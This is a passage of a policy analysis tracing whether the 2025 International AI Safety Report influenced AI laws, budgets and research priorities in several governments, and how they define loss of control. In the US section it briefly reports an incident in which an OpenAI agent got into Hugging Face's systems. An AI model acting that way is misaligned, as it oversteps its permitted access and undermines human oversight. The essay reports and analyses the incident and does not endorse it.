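The 2025 Report could not have caused Canada's most important decision on AI law, because the country's AI bill died when Parliament was suspended on 6 January 2025, more than three weeks before the report came out. A new AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. The budget of November 2025 provided over C$900 million for computing infrastructure. No known Canadian decision of the period is based on the report, even though its chair also advises the country's safety institute.

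### The EU and California

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. The Act became law in 2024 and set a deadline for the code, so the decision to write one cannot have been based on the 2025 Report.

The code requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks, including loss of control. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce such risks, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 Report, was one of its vice-chairs. The people drafting the code therefore knew the report's findings well. But they would have known the research anyway, so we cannot infer from this overlap what the report itself added.

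California came closest to basing policy on the reports. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts to advise him on a better approach. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had signed the 2023 proposal for a panel on AI like the UN's climate panel. The group's June 2025 report cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

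Three months later, Newsom signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues had recommended process rules of this kind. In the law's opening findings, the legislature credits the expert group with "sound principles" for AI policy. It also expresses concern about catastrophic risks from malicious use and malfunctions, two of the 2025 Report's three risk categories, and mentions loss of control.

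So a law cites an expert report that cites the International AI Safety Report. The link is weak because California's experts also drew on much other material, including the history of tobacco and energy regulation, and their advice might have been much the same without the International AI Safety Report. The test also requires legislators to cite that report themselves, and they did not.

### The United States government

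President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies on 23 January 2025, six days before the 2025 Report was published. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, nevertheless recommended research on how AI models work internally and how to control them. The 2025 Report recommends similar research, but the plan does not cite the Report.

Members of Congress who took up loss of control in late 2026 based their arguments on incidents. Twenty-six members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety on 19 November. According to Smalley (2026), its founders cited the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic's disclosures about its own models. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups had also cited the summer's incidents, along with whistleblowers' accounts, as proof that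 the government should set binding standards.

By early December, there were three serious bills on advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law, so there is no decision yet to apply the test to.

### Research priorities without money

Researchers used the report most directly to plan more research. In April 2025, over 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore, and in May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Singapore Consensus states that it builds on the 2025 Report. Bengio was one of the organisers, and Mindermann and Casper contributed.

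The 2025 Report set out what researchers knew and where the gaps were. The consensus sorts the work needed to fill those gaps into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. This makes it much more convenient than the report for a government funding safety research, because an official could turn each area into a call for proposals.

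Singapore's government hosted the meeting, but neither it nor any other government promised money in the document. The consensus would be evidence of grounding use if a ministry cited it, and through it the report, when setting up a grant programme. No such programme is known. For now, the consensus shows researchers using the report, which many of them helped write, to argue for research that many would do themselves.

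### What a missing citation cannot show

A report can influence officials who never mention it. The UK's AI Security Institute hosted the report's secretariat, and the civil servants who collated comments on loss of control may have worked near those who drafted funding bids. Press releases and ministers' answers are also short and often cite no scientific source. The Treasury's passage on AI security in October 2026 cites none, so the report's absence from it is weak evidence that the report had no influence.

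Documents that do name their sources are more informative. Burnham named the institute and the AI companies, Ayres named the Seoul summit, and the founders of the House caucus named two incidents. None of them mentioned the report, though they easily could have. This suggests that they didn't have it much in mind, or that they expected their audiences to find the other reasons more persuasive.

The lack of citations is also stronger evidence across several decisions than in one. Suppose officials cite a report in 30 percent of the decisions it influences. If it had influenced one decision, the chance of finding no citation would be 70 percent. If it had influenced eight separate decisions, the chance would be 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 6 percent. The real chance would be higher because several of the decisions came from the same government, which may not usually cite research. Even so, the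 report is unlikely to have been a major reason for most of the decisions in the table.

Even a citation of the 2025 Report would not have shown that Kyle kept the institute working on risks from AI models because of it. The institute had worked on loss of control since 2023, so he might have made the same decision without the report.

### Shared words and trained officials

Supporters of the report can argue that budgets are a poor measure of its influence. On this view, the report gives officials in many countries a shared vocabulary for the risks, and its panel members learn enough from it to advise their own governments. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 argument that shared understanding comes before collective action supports this view.

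Terms more distinctive than "loss of control" are better evidence of the reports' influence, because the UK government was already using that phrase in 2023. Before peers' January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library gave them the 2025 Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control, which it credited to the report, and the report's assessment of existing AI systems. California's law includes the report's categories of malicious use and malfunction. The UN Panel adopted the term "evidence dilemma", though Bengio co-chairs the panel.

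The terms still varied. The peers' debate arose from a speech in which the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, warned in his own words of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In July 2025, six months after the 2025 Report defined loss of control, the research organisation RAND told the UK government that governments and developers still needed a clear, shared definition.

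An MP followed this up in February 2026, asking how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's written answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), began by saying that many experts took the possibility seriously. He had used almost the same words in December (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). "Many experts" is stronger than the report's "some experts", and Narayan's wording leaves out those who consider the risk implausible.

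The EU's code of practice also defines loss of control differently. Its definition includes cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they later regain it. The 2026 Report's narrower definition would exclude many of these cases, so officials in Brussels and London could use the same phrase for very different dangers.

The evidence that work on the reports trained officials is weaker, but Australia offers a plausible example. It nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, CSIRO, to the panel for the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues, according to the Australian government's page on that edition. The industry department lists CSIRO among the new institute's partners. Zhu had spent months commenting on the evidence, so he was well placed to explain it to the people spending the A$29.9 million.

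It is not public whether he or the UK's secretariat did so. Interviews with panel members, or civil servants' advice to ministers before the 2025 spending review, would be much better evidence than another search for citations.
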